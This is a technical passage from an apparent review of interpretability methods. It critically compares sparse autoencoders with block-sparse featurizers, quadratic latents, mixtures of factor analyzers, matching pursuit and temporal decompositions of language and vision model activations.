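After three digits, the state is always known, so the table contains every possible belief. Each belief consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. The seven rows give seven points, and the theory predicts that the activations will contain this arrangement.

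The rows for 10 and 01 show why the theory requires a network to represent more than the probabilities for the next token. In both cases, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the digit after it must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A network that merged the two beliefs would predict the next digit just as well but would do worse on the one after it.

To test the theory, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from chosen processes, calculated the correct belief for every input, and fitted a linear regression from activations to beliefs. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, and its beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. A two-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional final-layer activations closely matched this fractal. The match improved gradually during training and held on the 80% of the data left out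 of the regression. When the team shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so a regression would not find the fractal in just any activations.

Mess3 is still a weak test of the claim about beliefs. In this process, different beliefs give different next-token predictions, and the distances between predictions match the distances between beliefs. A network that stored only its next-token predictions would show much the same fractal.

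The other process, which produces two random bits followed by their XOR, separates the two explanations because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token prediction. Distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between their representations in the network, while distances between next-token predictions explained 31%. The regression recovered this geometry only from the activations of all layers joined together, not from the final layer or any other single layer. The theory allows the geometry to be missing from the final layer, which need not represent distinctions that don't affect the next token. However, joining the layers also gives the regression more inputs to fit with, and the shuffling test that Shai and colleagues describe was on Mess3, not on this process.

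The XOR result shows that the choice of what to decompose matters, because an SAE fitted to one layer could not have found this structure, whatever the shape of its parts. The theory also suggests a form for the parts. A belief is a set of non-negative weights that total 1, like the latents of SpaDE, so a decomposition could use one part for each hidden state. A sparsity penalty would often interfere with this decomposition, since several states usually remain possible at once.

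The theory does not require the representation to be linear. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves the XOR process perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. The fact that trained networks represent them linearly is therefore a finding about training. Keenan Pepper found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which process one token at a time. But a regression only shows that the beliefs are present. Shai and colleagues did not change the beliefs to see whether the predictions changed accordingly, or look for the mechanism that updates them.

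The larger obstacle is scale. These processes have three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Ordinary language would have far more hidden states than an activation has dimensions, so a network could hold only a compressed version of its beliefs, and the theory does not yet predict which parts it would keep. Researchers also cannot write down the hidden states of English, so they cannot calculate the correct beliefs to compare with the network's. The theory is more likely to help with a narrow task, such as a board game, in which the state is known.

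### A postulate about atomic features

Another option is to take the linear representation hypothesis itself as the premise and ask what follows from it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, state it as a postulate about a model that turns an input x into a vector f(x):

f(x) = Az(x) for every input x

The M columns of A, called atoms, are unit vectors. The weights z(x) are non-negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any input. A must also satisfy ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every v with at most 2K non-zero entries. This means two different choices of weights with at most K above zero can never produce the same vector, so the weights can be recovered from f(x). The postulate is stricter than the hypothesis as most researchers use it, because it must hold exactly and for everything in the vector.

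They prove from this postulate that the decomposition is unique among efficient ones. Any dictionary that reproduces f exactly must use at least K directions for some inputs. If it has the same M and K, it is the same dictionary with its columns reordered. If it has fewer than M directions, it must use at least 2K of them for some inputs.

Suppose that the seven days in the weekday circle are the only features, so that K = 1. The theorem then implies that a dictionary with fewer than seven directions must sometimes use two at once, as the version with three directions does. But the theorem only compares sparse dictionaries with one another. It gives no reason to prefer seven directions to a two-dimensional block, because the postulate has already excluded blocks.

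The proof also needs the weights to be rich, meaning that for every set of K atoms, there must be inputs that use exactly those atoms, with weights varied enough that no finite collection of smaller subspaces contains them all. Real concepts often fail this condition. If the vector in the weekday example can also represent French, K becomes 2, and richness requires an input that is both Monday and Tuesday. The condition also fails when one feature implies another, since every input about Labradors is also about dogs. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the directions are no longer unique in this second case. One can subtract any multiple of the dog direction from the Labrador direction and compensate by increasing the dog weight. This leaves the pattern of which latents are active on which inputs unchanged.

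**The recovery principle.** An SAE is usually much smaller than the true dictionary and sees only some kinds of text. The central result of the paper is that it should still find real atoms, starting with the most common. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common. If an SAE with m latents has the right sparsity K and a loss within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers every atom with

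pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C does not depend on m or M. The text must also be varied, in that whenever one atom is active, any other atom has some minimum chance of being inactive.

Intuitively, combined directions are wasteful. If trees and pavements usually appear together, a dictionary can save space by using one direction for both. But to describe a tree on its own, it then needs a second direction that cancels the pavement, and two directions are enough to represent trees and pavements separately.

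The guarantee is weak in practice. If the share of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the condition covers about the first √(m/C) atoms. For an SAE with 4,096 latents, that is 64 atoms even if C is as low as 1. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recover many more atoms in simulations, and they hope for a stronger theorem. They used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and provide versions checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

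A further theorem covers hierarchies in which each parent has two children. It predicts that a parent's latent can disappear and then return as the SAE gets larger. If an SAE has room for one latent for pets, that latent will mix the directions for pet, cat and dog, and it will be active for both animals. With room for two, the best pair is "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no latent is active for all pets. With room for three, the SAE can have separate latents for pet, cat and dog.

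This seems to contradict Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary cannot contain both a dog latent and a Labrador latent, because the two results assume different penalties. Dorrell assumed a penalty on the sum of the latents, so activating a second latent adds to the penalty. Peng and colleagues assume a fixed limit of K active latents, as in TopK, so a second latent adds no penalty until the limit is reached. Whether the parent returns may therefore depend on the researcher's choice of penalty as much as on the network.

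### Testing the atomic theory

The theory makes three predictions. Many latents in a small SAE should have matches in every larger one. SAEs trained on two different text datasets should share the latents that are common in both. Large enough SAEs should recover parents and children together.

Peng and colleagues tested these on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text, for uses such as search, whereas the SAEs discussed so far mostly decompose a language model's activation at a single token. The results may not carry over to a language model's internal activations, which the team names as a natural next test. They trained TopK SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on about 90 million embeddings. They counted two latents as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7,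 and allowed each latent only one match.

**Persistence.** About 70% of the latents in the SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in all five larger SAEs. The main experiment increased k, the number of active latents, from 32 in the smaller SAEs to 128 in the largest. Retraining three of the smaller ones with k = 128 usually lowered the figures:

| Latents | Larger SAEs compared | Gemini | Nemotron | Gemini, k = 128 | Nemotron, k = 128 |
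|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59% | 51% | 43% | 41% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 73% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48% | 39% | 39% | 42% |

When the team matched latents by how their activations correlate instead of by direction, 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents persisted at size 4,096. This persistence is hard to reconcile with the view that latents only become narrower as the dictionary grows. Training still isn't fully stable, because two SAEs of the same size that differ only in their random starting point learn many different latents.

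In SAEs with 16,384 latents, 26% to 59% of latents had a match in an SAE trained on different text, for example when one SAE was trained on datasets built from Wikipedia and the other was not. For principal components, the share with a match was mostly 0% and at most 15%.

**Hierarchies.** The team used the letters that begin a word, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they chose the latent that best identified it and scored it with F1 on held-out examples. The average score was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level. The best latent for words beginning with "a" showed the predicted loss and return. The table gives the share of held-out words that activated it, for four of the letter pairs:

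| Latents | k | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

However, k was four times larger in the last row. When the team also gave the smaller SAEs k = 128, the parent no longer disappeared and then returned. They conclude that feature splitting may mostly result from allowing too few active latents. This fits the theory, which requires the right sparsity, but it means that the larger dictionary did not bring the parent back.

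### What the results would look like without atoms

A successful prediction supports the postulate only if it would probably have failed had the postulate been false. Other kinds of structure are a more plausible alternative explanation than chance, because in 3,072 dimensions a similarity of 0.7 between two random directions is almost 39 standard deviations from zero.

One is a continuous manifold. Suppose a network represents a concept as a circle with no special points, and a small SAE covers it with seven evenly spaced latents and a larger one with twelve. Each of the seven directions lies within 15 degrees of one of the twelve, a similarity of at least 0.97, so all seven would count as persistent. Peng and colleagues also report a stricter rule that counts a pair only if neither latent has another partner above the threshold. This rule would reject most matches on such a circle. Under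 it, 25% to 57% of latents still matched between SAEs trained on different text, so finely covered curves can't account for much of the sharing.

Clusters of similar texts would survive the stricter rule. One latent the team lists under food responds to near-identical copies of a sentence about percent daily values. Any large enough SAE can lower its training loss by giving such a cluster its own latent, whether or not the rest of the embedding is a sum of atoms. The most common latents were also the most likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts, but we would expect this anyway because an SAE has more examples to learn them from.

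The comparison with principal components does little to exclude clusters. Principal components have to be perpendicular, and two with similar variance can rotate into each other after a small change in the data, so they would match poorly under almost any theory. A better comparison would be the share of k-means centres (the average positions of groups of similar texts) that persist across sizes. The team fitted k-means but compared how common the groups were instead. Their simulations, in which up to 99% of latents persisted, all contain planted atoms, so they don't show how much persistence to expect from data without atoms.

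The hierarchy results also have a simpler explanation. A larger SAE offers more latents to choose from, so the best score should tend to rise with size. Scoring on held-out examples keeps lucky choices from inflating the score but does not remove this advantage. The continent results also depended on the wording of the input, since SAEs of every size failed to reliably detect a city's continent until the team embedded questions such as "what continent is [city] in".

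The angle between related latents is more distinctive evidence. If "ab-" and "ap-" latents in a medium-sized SAE each contain some of the "a-" direction, they should point in similar directions and become less similar once "a-" has its own latent. Among the latents chosen for "a" and its letter pairs, the median similarity fell from 0.14 at 32,768 latents to 0.01 at 131,072. Clusters alone would not predict this drop, although k also doubled between the two SAEs.

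Peng and colleagues argue that the atomic theory can also accommodate manifolds. They recovered the curved arrangement of the 366 dates of the year from the activations of twelve month-related latents, without using the latents' directions. As in the bag-of-words networks, a circle can come from one-dimensional features that are active together. But an SAE that had divided a truly continuous circle among twelve overlapping latents would produce the same arrangement. The team also chose the latents by exploring the data.

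All three predictions concern latents that match each other or a known category, so they don't test the part of the embedding that an SAE fails to reconstruct, where a violation of f(x) = Az(x) would be most likely to appear. The tests are good evidence that many common concepts have stable directions in these two models, which is close to the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis. They don't establish the strong version, which the postulate needs, because a model in which half of each vector had some other form could also pass them.

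## Building a geometric hypothesis into the decomposition

Once measurements or a theory suggest how a network arranges its features, a researcher can build that arrangement into the decomposition's architecture or penalty.

One way to derive a penalty is to describe how the activations might have arisen. Suppose that each activation is x = Dz plus random noise with variance σ², and that p(z) is the probability of the latents z before anyone has seen the activation. The most probable latents are then the ones that minimise

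‖x − Dz‖² − 2σ² log p(z)

If the latents are independent and larger values are exponentially less likely, the second term becomes the ordinary SAE penalty on the sum of the latents. A different hypothesis about the latents gives a different penalty.

### Blocks of directions

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, apply this method to features that need several dimensions. They start from the description by Bhalla and colleagues, in which an activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds. They also assume that each manifold lies in its own flat subspace of b dimensions:

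x = Σ D_g z_g + noise, summed over the few active blocks g

D_g is a block of b dictionary directions, and the b numbers in z_g give a position within the block. In their model, each block is usually inactive, and when it is active, every position within some radius is equally likely. The penalty is then a fixed amount for each active block. In a weekday block, the penalty is the same for Thursday as for Monday, and the same whether one or both coordinates are used. Using a separate latent for each day therefore no longer lowers the penalty.

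Finding the best set of active blocks exactly would take too long with a large dictionary, so Fel and colleagues propose three approximations, which they call block-sparse featurizers (BSFs):

| Version | Encoder | How it limits active blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | A linear map with its own weights | Keeps the k blocks with the longest z_g |
| Grassmannian | z_g = γD_gᵀx, where the directions in a block are perpendicular and γ is one learned number | Keeps the k blocks with the longest z_g |
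| Group lasso | A linear map with its own weights | Shortens every z_g by a learned threshold, removes those shorter than it, and penalises the sum of the lengths |

All three select blocks only by the length of z_g. If a block's axes rotate and its coordinates change to match, the block still represents the same points, so a single coordinate has no meaning on its own. Coordinates can also be negative. If a ReLU removed the negative values, a two-dimensional block with axes at 0 and 90 degrees would cover only the quarter of the weekday circle that contains Monday and Tuesday.

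Training minimises the reconstruction error by gradient descent. An extra loss term trains the next k blocks in the ranking to reconstruct what the selected blocks missed. The Grassmannian version also makes the directions in each block perpendicular again every 20 steps.

Fel and colleagues first tested the BSFs on synthetic data with 64 line segments and 64 curved shapes in 128 dimensions, adding four of them together in each data point. For each shape, they took the block whose activity best predicted the shape's presence and measured how much of the shape's contribution that block reconstructed. The three BSFs averaged an R² of 0.93 to 0.97. A TopK SAE reached 0.53, even though it could use as many latents as the shape had dimensions.

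In a less favourable independent test, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) trained the Grassmannian version on the same kind of data and got 0.77, as reported in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*. Part of the gap may come from tuning, since Fel and colleagues reported the best of many settings. Across ten runs with different random starting points, the decomposition nearly always assigned one block each to line segments, spheres, helices and tori, but it sometimes split other shapes between two. Changing the number of blocks did not prevent the splitting, and allowing more active blocks made it worse.

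Blocks reduce feature splitting but don't eliminate it. When two blocks split one manifold, they usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of it. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting by skipping any block that overlaps too much with one already selected. This raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90% on data in which some manifolds tended to occur together.

### Seven directions or one block

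The weekday circle shows the advantages and disadvantages of using a block. Suppose activations have 768 dimensions, as in GPT-2 small, and the seven days lie on a circle in a plane.

| | Seven single directions | One two-dimensional block |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the dictionary | 7 × 768 = 5,376 | 2 × 768 = 1,536 |
| Active units for one day | 1 latent of 7, holding one number | 1 block, holding two numbers |
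| Tuesday | The Tuesday latent is 1 | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Midnight between Tuesday and Wednesday | Two latents at 0.55, if two may be active | An angle of 77 degrees |
| Changing Tuesday to Wednesday | Switch one latent off and another on | Rotate by 51 degrees |

An encoder with its own weights doubles both dictionary parameter counts, apart from a few offsets. The Grassmannian version uses the dictionary as its encoder, so it needs only the 1,536 parameters and the shared γ.

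With seven directions, the researcher can label each latent from the texts that activate it, and the active latent then gives the day. The order of the days appears only in the angles between the directions. With a block, the length of z_g gives the strength of the weekday feature and the angle gives the position in the week, but the researcher has to plot labelled examples to find which angle means Monday. Fel and colleagues recommend using the principal components of a block's contributions as its axes. This does not help when the points form a perfect circle, because they vary equally in every direction.

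The saving also depends on choosing the right block size. The weekdays in GPT-2 are closer to a cone than a flat circle, and a block for the cone would need 2,304 numbers. A block of any size describes only the flat space that contains a shape, so the researcher still has to look at where the activations lie within that space.

### Blocks in vision models

Fel and colleagues trained 288 BSFs on the 768-dimensional final layer of DINOv3. Reconstruction improved with more blocks, more active blocks and larger blocks, so they could not use it to choose the best block size. They used description length instead, which measures how compactly a code describes the data. By this measure, the best sizes were two to four dimensions for the Grassmannian version and one to three for the vanilla one. The differences between neighbouring sizes were small, and Fel and colleagues consider the general preference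 for blocks more reliable than any particular size.

They also estimated how accurate a reconstruction needs to be by rounding the activations more and more coarsely. Classifying images and marking out objects worked almost as well down to an R² of about 0.8, while estimating depth needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. These figures are a useful guide, but rounding spreads small errors over the whole activation, while a featurizer may lose one feature entirely.

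Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that most concepts in vision models are multi-dimensional, usually with two to four dimensions. They base this on the stable rank of about 32,000 blocks, which is 1 if a block varies in only one direction and equals the block's number of dimensions if it varies equally in all of them. The average stable rank stayed between two and four even when blocks had 16 dimensions available.

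An average of three does not show what share of concepts are multi-dimensional, because the average would be the same if a third of the blocks had one dimension and the rest had four. A block may also contain several unrelated features. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three straight-line features in one three-dimensional block in their synthetic tests, which would give a high stable rank without any multi-dimensional feature. To rule this out, a researcher could apply the reducibility scores of Engels and colleagues to each block.

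The older image model InceptionV1 has well-known neurons that each respond to curves of a particular orientation. Fel and colleagues found a single 16-dimensional block that was active for all orientations. As a curve turned through 360 degrees, 59% of the variance in the block's output came from going round a circle once, 18% from a pattern that repeated every 180 degrees, and 12% from one that repeated every 120 degrees. The 180-degree pattern explains why some curve neurons respond twice per turn. When the team replaced everything except the basic circle with noise of the same strength, the two faster patterns fell to 0.04% each, so the block had not produced them.

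Orientation is one quantity, with an intrinsic dimension of 1, but a two-dimensional block would have lost about 40% of this variation. A researcher who measured only the intrinsic dimension would have made the block much too small.

For each of 1,000 classes of photographs, the team looked for the block that best identified the class. Blocks had higher F1 scores than single directions at every level of sparsity. However, the team used the class labels to fit the best direction within each block, which isn't possible with a single direction. A stronger result comes from images of twelve computer-generated objects with the light moving around them. One block's length followed the brightness on every object, and another block's length followed the amount of shadow.

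**Steering.** The team also trained a BSF on SDXL, a model that generates images from text. They prompted SDXL for a pretzel, then fixed the pretzel block at chosen positions during four steps of generation. Nearby positions gave similar pretzels, and moving across the block changed how they were twisted. Blocks for hats and cups of coffee behaved similarly. The positions followed the region that real activations occupy, which should keep the images realistic. These grids of example images show that position within a block affects the output, but they include no scored comparison to steering with an SAE.

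Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained BSFs on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Removing blocks affected the features as expected, but most features were spread over several blocks, so the researchers had to remove many blocks at once. Fel and colleagues themselves expect block sparsity to work poorly for language and video if used directly.

### Quadratic latents

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, keep single latents but let each one respond to a curved region. An ordinary latent depends on the dot product of the activation with one direction. Theirs adds up squared dot products:

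zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx = Σⱼ λⱼ(vⱼ · x)²

The vⱼ are perpendicular directions, and the weights λⱼ can be positive or negative. The number of non-zero weights is the latent's rank.

For the weekday circle, a latent with two perpendicular directions in the plane, each with a weight of 1, gives the squared distance from the centre. It is 1 for all seven days and 0 if the text mentions none of them. It can separate a ring from a concept inside it, unlike the combinations of ReLU latents that Zhang and colleagues studied. A latent with one positive and one negative weight detects one direction in the absence of another.

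The paper compares three versions. An atomic latent has a single squared term. A composite latent combines a few directions from a shared pool, and a quadratic latent has no limit on its rank. All of them reconstruct the table of products xxᵀ instead of the activation x:

xxᵀ ≈ Σᵢ zᵢWᵢ

For 768 dimensions, this table has 589,824 entries. Training avoids building it because the dot product of two such tables, xxᵀ and yyᵀ, is (x · y)². The penalty measures how evenly each latent's activity is spread over a batch of tokens. It is 0 if all the activity is on one token and 1 if every token has the same amount. Shrinking a latent does not change this measure. In the composite version, training also keeps only 0.1% of the weights that connect latents to the pool.

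In every layer tested of the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 language model, quadratic latents had the lowest reconstruction error and atomic latents the highest. This is weak evidence for curved features, because the more flexible types of latent include the more restricted ones as special cases and should fit at least as well. At layer 18, five dimensions captured most composite latents well, while quadratic latents mostly had high rank. The low rank of the composite latents therefore partly results from the limits on their weights.

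When Dooms and colleagues trained autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed by 15% to 50%, but the subspaces that all the latents covered together agreed by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity. Researchers should therefore be more cautious about interpreting a single latent than about interpreting the space the latents cover together.

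Squaring discards the sign, so an atomic latent pointing towards Monday has a value of 1 for Monday but also 0.81 for Thursday and Friday, which lie almost opposite Monday. Likewise, no latent confined to a circle of months can distinguish January from July. The researcher can still tell the two months apart by projecting the original activations onto the latent's directions, as the team does in its plots.

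If x = a + b, the table xxᵀ contains the mixed terms abᵀ and baᵀ as well as aaᵀ and bbᵀ. Ten active features give 45 pairs, each with its own mixed terms, so an activation that is a sum of a few features may not be a short sum in the table. Dooms and colleagues leave it to future work to test how removing these latents affects the model's output.

### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, assume that activations form clusters, each of which varies in a few directions of its own. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), describes an activation in region k as

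x = μ_k + W_k z + noise

Here μ_k is the centre of the region, the columns of W_k are its local directions, and z is the position relative to the centre. Directions in one region may not mean anything in another. The model calculates the probability that an activation came from each region, and these probabilities sum to 1, like the latents of SpaDE.

The team trained MFAs with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with ten directions per region. They used K-means clustering of 4 million activations to set the starting centres, then used gradient descent to adjust the centres, directions, noise and region sizes to maximise the probability of 100 million activations. Some regions contained a single word in different contexts, while others covered a theme such as films.

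To test whether the regions contain information that the models use, the team tried to change one property of an entity, such as a city's continent, without changing the others. A second task, on multiple-choice questions, tested the model's internal pointer to the position of the right answer. The table compares the accuracy of these interventions with that of SAEs and of DAS, which learns directions for the property from labelled examples:

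| Property | Gemma: SAE | Gemma: MFA | Gemma: DAS | Llama: SAE | Llama: MFA | Llama: DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the SAEs in every row, although both methods needed labelled examples to select which parts to use. The centres alone were enough for the three geographical properties in Gemma. For the answer position, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the local directions.

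Moving an activation towards a region's centre also steered the model better than adding an SAE direction in most settings. The median score was roughly twice as high in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, but prompting the model still worked better. In the test, the models continued the phrase "I think that", which contains little information for the intervention to destroy. In a longer text, moving towards a centre would also weaken everything else in the activation.

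Shafran and colleagues also report that interpretable parts made up 96% of an MFA decomposition, compared with 29% for an SAE. They used 50 activations per method and judged MFA and SAE parts by different procedures. The score excludes whatever the decomposition fails to reconstruct.

The form's main weakness, which SpaDE shares, is that it suits concepts that exclude one another. If a text can mention any of seven days in any of ten languages, a sum needs separate parts for days and languages, but a region model may need 70 regions unless local directions can cover some of the combinations. On the synthetic sums of shapes, Fel and colleagues measured an R² of 0.38 for MFA. When they kept its subspaces but added several of them together, R² rose to 0.88, so MFA had found useful subspaces but combined them badly.

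That test used data made of sums, which put MFA at a disadvantage. The results on language models suggest that clusters are still useful. But a region often covers only part of a concept. For 61% of the regions the team examined, at least one of the three nearest regions had the same theme, and for 20% all three did. A researcher may therefore have to group regions afterwards, much as with SAE latents.

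### Hierarchies

For hierarchical concepts, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, start from earlier evidence that language models represent broad and narrow concepts in perpendicular subspaces. They call this conditional orthogonality. If dᵢ and dⱼ are the directions of two concepts at different levels of a hierarchy, then

dᵢ · dⱼ = 0

Concepts at the same level, such as cat and dog, may overlap as much as they like.

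Their SAE replaces the encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that finds one direction at a time:

1. Start with the whole activation, minus a constant vector, as the remainder r.
2. Find the dictionary direction d with the largest dot product d · r.
3. Add d · r to the latent for that direction and subtract (d · r)d from the remainder.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

Suppose the direction for animal is (1, 0, 0), cat is (0, 1, 0) and dog is (0, 0.6, 0.8). An activation with 2 units of animal and 1 of dog is (2, 0.6, 0.8). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, 0.6 and 1, so cat gets a positive score although the text has no cat in it. Matching pursuit removes animal first, which leaves (0, 0.6, 0.8), then removes dog, which leaves nothing, so it never selects cat. With only three directions, an ordinary encoder could also cancel the false score by using weights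 that differ from the dictionary directions. When there are more directions than dimensions, no linear encoder can cancel every such overlap.

Training then fits the dictionary by minimising reconstruction error through all of these steps. On synthetic trees, Costa and colleagues found that only matching pursuit preserved both the overlap within levels and the separation between them. The comparison covered several degrees of overlap, with ten runs each, and included SAEs designed for hierarchies. A researcher can also add steps after training without increasing the reconstruction error on an activation, because each step removes the part of the remainder that lies along the chosen direction.

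However, the architecture does not guarantee a hierarchy. After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just removed, but this holds for any dictionary of unit-length directions. A dictionary could still contain one direction for "animal plus dog", which would explain in one step what otherwise takes two. The procedure also handles siblings badly when they occur together. If an input contains one unit each of cat and dog, both score 1.6. If the algorithm selects cat first, it gives cat 1.6 and dog 0.64 instead of 1 each.

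Finding features in sequence may also reveal ones that the network cannot easily use. Each remainder depends on the earlier selections, so a single linear step cannot recover some latents. Costa and colleagues consider this an advantage because they found meaningful features of this kind in models that combine images and text. But the next layer does not run matching pursuit, so a researcher should intervene on these features to check whether that layer responds to them.

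### Change over tokens

All of these forms treat each token separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show what this assumes about language. The SAE loss is a sum over tokens, so the corresponding probability model is a product:

p(z₁, …, z_T) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_T)

Under this model, the latents at one token are independent of the latents at the next, and the number of active latents has the same distribution throughout a text. Shuffling the order of the tokens' activations would not change the loss.

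Neither assumption matched the activations of the two language models the team studied. The intrinsic dimension increased with position in the text, presumably because later tokens have more context to represent. The activations at up to 500 preceding tokens could also account for as much as 80% of the variance in the current token's activation. In a 2,000-dimensional space, 500 random vectors would account for about 25%, but the team compared the result with a baseline.

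An SAE can still learn slow features despite this mismatch. A latent for French can stay active through a whole French passage if that fits the activations, but the loss does not reward this consistency. A more serious problem arises when the activations vary locally in at least as many directions as the SAE has active latents. Lubana and colleagues prove that accurate reconstruction then requires even neighbouring activations to use different latents.

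Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two perpendicular parts:

x_t = predictable part + novel part

A learned attention mechanism, similar to the one in a language model, uses the earlier activations to compute a direction that represents the context. The predictable part is the projection of x_t onto this direction. The novel part is a sparse sum of dictionary directions, as in an SAE, and only this part has to be independent from one token to the next. Training adjusts the attention mechanism and the dictionary so that the two parts add up to a reconstruction of x_t.

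In the team's tests, the predictable part separated the events in a story and followed the turns of a conversation. It also reflected the right reading of garden-path sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which mislead the reader at first. Existing SAEs did much worse on these tasks. Researchers can label the latents of the novel part with the same automatic tools they use for SAEs.

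The method would not distinguish slowly changing features from predictable ones. In a diary that lists Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday in turn, the day changes quickly, but it may appear in the predictable part because the context predicts it. A feature that starts suddenly and then lasts for a page would move from the novel part to the predictable part. The predictable part is also not sparse, so a researcher has to decompose it further to learn which concepts it contains.

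### Choices that remain open

Block size is the most obvious unsettled choice. Concepts differ in dimension, but each BSF uses one size for all blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions. Selecting the longest blocks chose three-dimensional ones too often, and correcting for size chose one-dimensional ones too often. Two other selection rules also failed. They calculated that a correct assignment of features to blocks would have had a lower loss, but training did not find it because features settled early in blocks of the wrong size.

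A researcher can make all blocks larger than the features are likely to need and measure how many dimensions each block uses, as Fel and colleagues did. However, large blocks have room for unrelated features, while small blocks split large features. It therefore makes sense to fit at least two sizes and keep only the conclusions that hold at every size. The number of active blocks is as hard to choose as the number of active latents in a TopK SAE.

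Keeping a plain SAE and grouping its latents afterwards avoids some of these choices. Groups can have any size, and the researcher can change them without retraining. SAEs with labelled latents are already public for models such as Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. If the grouping is wrong, the researcher can still use the individual latents.

Jerpelea and Ananthram compared this approach with a BSF that had the same number of parameters. The figures are the average R² for each shape:

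| Method | Shapes occur independently | Some shapes occur together |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped afterwards (two methods) | 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.41 and 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping recovered much of the structure but became less accurate when unrelated shapes occurred together, because it relies on which latents are active at the same time. This is a realistic concern in language, where many unrelated concepts share a topic. Fel and colleagues point out that grouping also takes extra computation, and Jerpelea and Ananthram had little success with it on real vision models.

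Even so, a plain SAE is a reasonable default for language models, where BSFs have little evidence behind them so far. A specialised form is worth the trouble when a measurement that does not depend on an SAE has already shown the property it assumes:

| Observed property | How to check for it | Candidate form | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept varies in several dimensions and adds to others | Principal components of controlled sentences | Block-sparse featurizer | Wrong block size, or one feature split between blocks |
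| Curvature: a concept follows a curve that spans more dimensions than it has itself | Compare the local dimension with the number of principal components | A block large enough for the whole curve | Unrelated features share the block |
| Curvature: a concept surrounds another or lies at a fixed distance from a centre | Plot both concepts in the same plane | Composite quadratic latents | Opposite points look the same |
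| Separate clusters, each with its own variation | Cluster the activations and compare directions across clusters | Mixture of factor analyzers | Too many regions if features combine freely |
| Hierarchy: broad and narrow concepts are perpendicular | Measure angles between labelled concepts at different levels | Matching-pursuit SAE | Combined directions, or features the next layer does not use |
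| Slow change over tokens | Predict activations from earlier tokens and compare with a baseline | Temporal Feature Analysis | Predictable but fast changes look like slow ones |
| No clear pattern, or several at once | Results differ between checks | Plain SAE, with latents grouped afterwards | Concepts that occur together merge |

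## Decomposing weights instead of activations

Methods that use blocks, regions or quadratic latents differ in the form of their parts, but they all decompose activations. Some researchers decompose the weights instead, partly because activations may contain structure that the network never uses.

### Structure that the network ignores

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) distinguish features of the activations, which summarise the statistical patterns at one layer, from features of the model, which are the quantities its later computations depend on. They argue that any method studying each layer's activations in isolation, such as an SAE, is likely to find features of the activations.

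Activations contain some structure that comes from the data and that the network does not use. Suppose a network takes in two numbers and treats them as independent, although every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve. The activations will lie on a curve too, and a researcher could easily conclude that the network had learned the curve. Real training data contains far more regularities than a network can exploit, and many of them carry over into the activations.

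Even when the network uses a curve, an SAE may divide it in the wrong places. An SAE might cover the curve with 500 latents while later layers use 100 directions, spaced more closely along the stretches that matter for the task. The activations don't show which stretches matter. Smith's example of colours and shapes raises the same problem, since a sparsity penalty can favour one latent for "red square" even if later layers use colour and shape separately.

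The network's own arithmetic also leaves by-products. For example, four neurons can approximate x² for inputs between −2 and 2:

x² ≈ ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(−x − 1)

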